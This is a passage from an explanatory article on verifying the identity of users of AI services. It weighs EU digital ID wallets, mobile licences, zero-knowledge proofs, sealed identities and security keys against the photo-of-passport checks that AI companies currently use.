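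Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on January 2, 2027 with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*). Estonia only began looking for a supplier in May 2026, and RIA expected signing a contract could take about a year.

Public services that need electronic identification must accept the wallets from the end of 2026, and some private companies must do so from the end of 2027. RIA gives banking, telecoms, health care, energy, transport and education as examples of the private sectors affected. AI services are not among these examples, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be free to refuse the wallets even then. A company that wants to accept the wallets must register and get an access certificate, and Estonia's register will not open until around the turn of the year.

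### Who would be left out, and who could cheat

An AI company with users around the world can't rely on wallets that only a few countries have launched. It would have to keep the photo check for people without a recent phone or a government credential. If 30% of users presented a credential and the rest photographed a passport, the vendor's archive would be 30% smaller. That would help those 30%, but the vendor would still be an attractive target.

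The photo check would also remain the easier way in for impostors. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that on three of six adult sites whose checks differ by country, someone could verify in one country and use the account in another where that kind of check wasn't available. A criminal with a false licence would likewise choose the photo check over the wallet. An AI company could require a credential for its most dangerous features once enough of the people who need those features have one.

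Even a credential that is hard to forge is easy to lend. A person could unlock a phone for a friend, or answer strangers' verification requests for money. In one study, 13 of the 15 adult sites tested let a verified account play videos on two devices at once. Zero-knowledge proofs could make lending harder to detect, because a service that can't link two visits can't tell that 1,000 people were verified with the same phone. If the credential instead gave each service a permanent pseudonym for its owner, the AI company would see the same pseudonym 1,000 times and could block it.

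An impostor might also persuade the authority to issue a credential in someone else's name. That credential would be more convincing than a forged card, so the system depends on how well the authority checks people before issuing one.

### Would governments be able to watch?

Digital rights groups have warned that the EU wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). How easy tracking becomes depends on technical choices that users can't see. In the presentation described above, the licensing authority plays no part after step 2, so it doesn't learn where the person shows the licence. But the standard for mobile licences also allows an online mode in which the checker fetches the data from the authority during the check, as *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out. The authority could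 then keep a list of every AI service, bar and clinic that requested the data.

Checks for revoked credentials can leak the same information. If the AI company asks the authority about one licence, the authority learns that the licence holder is signing up. The company can avoid this by downloading the status of a large group of credentials and looking up the one it needs. ShadowPath also hides from the AI company which credential is being checked.

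### Do credentials just move the target?

Wallets also concentrate risk and influence in a few places. A thief who stole an authority's signing key could produce credentials for invented people, and every service that trusted the authority would accept them until the authority replaced the key. A flaw in a widely used wallet or proof library could affect millions of users at once. Google and Apple would also gain influence, because their phones provide the protected hardware that the credentials rely on.

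These would be serious failures, but unlike the theft of an archive, the theft of a key wouldn't reveal anyone's face or birth date, and an authority can replace the key. Licensing authorities hold large databases of portraits and addresses that can also leak. Those databases exist whether or not anyone builds a wallet, while an identity vendor's archive is an extra copy of the data.

### Can the company still trace an abuser?

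An anonymous proof of age can't keep out a banned user or help the police find someone who does serious harm. A pseudonym is enough to enforce a ban, because a banned user would return under the same one, but the police can't tell from it who the person is.

Sealed identities could fill that gap. The phone encrypts the holder's name so that only an independent body can decrypt it, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the credential. The AI company stores the encrypted name but can't read it. If a court approves, the independent body decrypts that one record. A thief who broke into the AI company would get thousands of encrypted names but not the key to read them. Ryan's design can also include an authorised lookup for legal cases, which reduces privacy, though he argues the loss is limited and predictable.

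The independent body then becomes a target, but it holds only the key, so a thief would also have to steal the records from elsewhere. Splitting the key among several organisations would make that harder. If someone used a borrowed phone, the sealed name would be the lender's. Sealing is also less useful to an AI company that wants to vet people before giving them access, for example by checking their names against sanctions lists.

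### Why AI companies may refuse digital IDs for now

OpenAI refuses mobile driving licences and digital ID cards, listing them with photocopies, screenshots and electronic replicas. One likely reason is that its check begins with a camera, and a photo of a licence on a phone screen is no better than a screenshot. The picture doesn't contain the issuing authority's digital signature, so anyone could fake it with an image editor. To accept a mobile licence properly, OpenAI or its vendor would have to request the signed data from the wallet through a separate process.

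Building that process may not seem worthwhile yet. The photo check has to stay for everyone else, and each country or state adds an authority whose keys the software must recognise. The standards are also still changing. Fujie and Suzuki note that the SD-JWT VC format was on its 22nd draft, and that a label they had used in their tests had since changed. A company might also prefer the same kind of evidence from every user when it reviews an appeal.

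These are practical obstacles, not security arguments against digital IDs. A valid signature from a licensing authority is much stronger evidence than a photograph of a plastic card. OpenAI and Anthropic could begin by accepting digital IDs in one country or for one use, such as checking age, and keep camera-based checks for the rest.

### When a company check and a security key are enough

Some users don't need to show a personal document. If a hospital wants its security team to use a less restricted model, the AI company mainly needs to know that the hospital exists, that it made the request, and which accounts belong to the team. Public registers can confirm the first. A signed contract, a payment from the hospital's bank account or a letter to its registered address can help confirm the second, and the hospital's administrator can list the accounts. The hospital presumably checked its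 employees' identities when it hired them.

OpenAI already does something like this for advertisers and some enterprises that apply to Daybreak. Anthropic still asks for one person's photo ID, which probably adds little for an established customer with a contract and a known administrator. It adds more for a newly registered company, because a criminal can set one up cheaply and there may be nobody else to vouch for it.

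Security keys then make sure the approved person is the one who signs in. The device creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website and stores the private key where software can't copy it. At sign-in, it signs a random number together with the website's address, so a signature captured by a fake site won't work on the real one. The AI company stores only the public keys, which a thief couldn't use to sign in.

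A security key doesn't identify its owner, and anyone can buy several, so it can't replace the first check of an independent researcher or enforce a limit of one account per person. But it can replace repeated checks, such as the one Daybreak Blue users face after their security setup lapses. If OpenAI asked everyone to register a spare key at the start, a user who lost one key could use the other to prove they were the same person, and the vendor would not need a second photo of their passport.
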